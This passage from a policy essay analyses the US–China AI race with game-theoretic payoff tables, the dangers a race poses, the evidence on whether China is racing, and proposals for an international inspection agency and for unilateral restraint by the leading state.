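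| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

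Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, which include war, misuse and loss of control. Laws, treaties and safety research all take time, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Even with the lower value, each country still does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

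They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage after all. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. Racing and holding back are now equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races. A government that saw even a small chance of its rival racing would therefore still have a reason to race.

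Holding back becomes the better choice only when the final change raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. Countries that cooperate could share safety research, agree on rules and lower the risk of war. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is less than two in three. The case against racing therefore depends more on trust and verification than on doubts about the decisive advantage.

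According to a footnote in the same paper, a mutual race could be worse than defeat if it might lead to human extinction. This possibility could matter more than any of these changes. If a mutual race is valued at −1 in the third row, holding back is never worse than racing, even against a rival that races. However, a country that holds back alone is still at risk, because its rival could lose control of a superintelligence that threatens everyone. The payoff for holding back alone should therefore fall too, and the better choice depends on how much more dangerous the race becomes when a second country joins it.

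The game also treats the rival's choice as fixed, although a country's own behaviour can change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as each government's preparations convince the other that it must race too.

### The dangers of a race, and whether China is in one

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: the United States could lose it, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They think a race would increase the risk of war partly because many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

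The danger of losing control grows with the number of competitors, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be about 40 per cent.

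Whether the United States has to accept these dangers depends on whether China is racing. American officials often talk as if it is. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, found little evidence of a race in China's public statements or investments. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them believe it, but technology companies also use it to argue against regulation.

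The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has loosened chip export controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. By mid-2026 it had no formal government project to build AGI, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

This evidence comes from public sources, and a government trying to win such a race would have good reasons to hide its efforts. Chinese companies are competing hard, and their best models are not far behind American ones. But a secret national project on the necessary scale would need enormous numbers of chips, which China is short of, and would probably draw researchers away from companies that are still publishing their work. The evidence supports ordinary commercial rivalry better than a state-led race for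 world domination. The rivalry could quickly become such a race if Chinese leaders decided that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage over them.

### An atomic agency for quantum computing and AI

In a Futurium essay, Kop proposes an "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and would give countries a way to verify each other's conduct. Kop suggests that the European Union and its partners call a convention to set it up.

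If such an inspection agency worked, it would undermine both the premise that someone could gain a decisive lead and the premise that a hostile state or an uncontrollable AI would hold it. No state could pull far ahead in secret, and inspectors could stop a project that was losing control of its AI. The agency would not need to know which country was hostile.

An agency overseeing AI would need something to inspect. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and can be weighed by inspectors. Advanced AI requires large data centres, which are hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. If the cost of that ability continued to fall 13-fold a year, entirely because it needed less computing, a system that requires 100,000 chips today would require fewer than 50 in three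 years. An agency could probably slow down the countries at the frontier, but keeping older capabilities from everyone else would be much harder.

Few organisations can build a large quantum computer, so inspectors might find quantum computing easier to monitor than AI. But they could not detect a mathematical discovery that let a smaller quantum computer, or even an ordinary computer, break the encryption.

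The IAEA also has weaknesses as a model for overseeing AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited ones. An equivalent agency for AI that exempted the United States and China would miss the two countries most likely to gain a decisive lead. The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, a similar delay would be far too long.

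Rendall and colleagues think proposals of this kind face many of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy, such as how much monitoring states would accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful, because a race that endangers even the winner gives every country a reason to avoid it. They suggest that severe economic sanctions could punish cheating, though they admit that few detailed proposals for enforcement exist.

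### Restraint by the leader

The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a believable promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy. They separate two approaches:

- Costly signals are actions that would be expensive for a leader who did not mean them. A president might make a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken.
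- Foreclosure guarantees make an attack difficult or impossible. A leader might, for instance, help its rivals protect their nuclear forces.

Public promises are easier than foreclosure guarantees but weaker. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other states usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that dominated them all would no longer need their cooperation. Foreclosure guarantees avoid this problem, but many would need technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest also consider nearer-term measures, including instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and changing the rules on who can take the country to war.

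A promise of restraint can reassure a rival without being fully believed, because the rival's fear also depends on how likely it thinks a decisive advantage is and who it thinks would get it. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their government. Together, these imply a 6 per cent chance of destruction. A promise that halved the 40 per cent figure would reduce the overall chance to 3 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look unwise. If they were certain that AI could provide the advantage and that the United States would get it, the same promise would reduce the chance of destruction from 40 to 20 per cent.

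Restraint therefore works best when people doubt the scenario, while an agency is most valuable if the scenario is realistic. The leading state can also begin restraining itself without waiting for others. But restraint does nothing about a misaligned system, since a government can make promises only for AI it controls. It also doesn't protect the leading state's own citizens, because a president could keep every promise to Beijing and still use the same AI against Congress.

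Sharing safety research depends on fewer of the premises than either proposal, because it would help whether or not China is racing and whether or not a lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues recommend it because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method for making AI obey its developers would also make it more useful to a government that wanted to repress its people.
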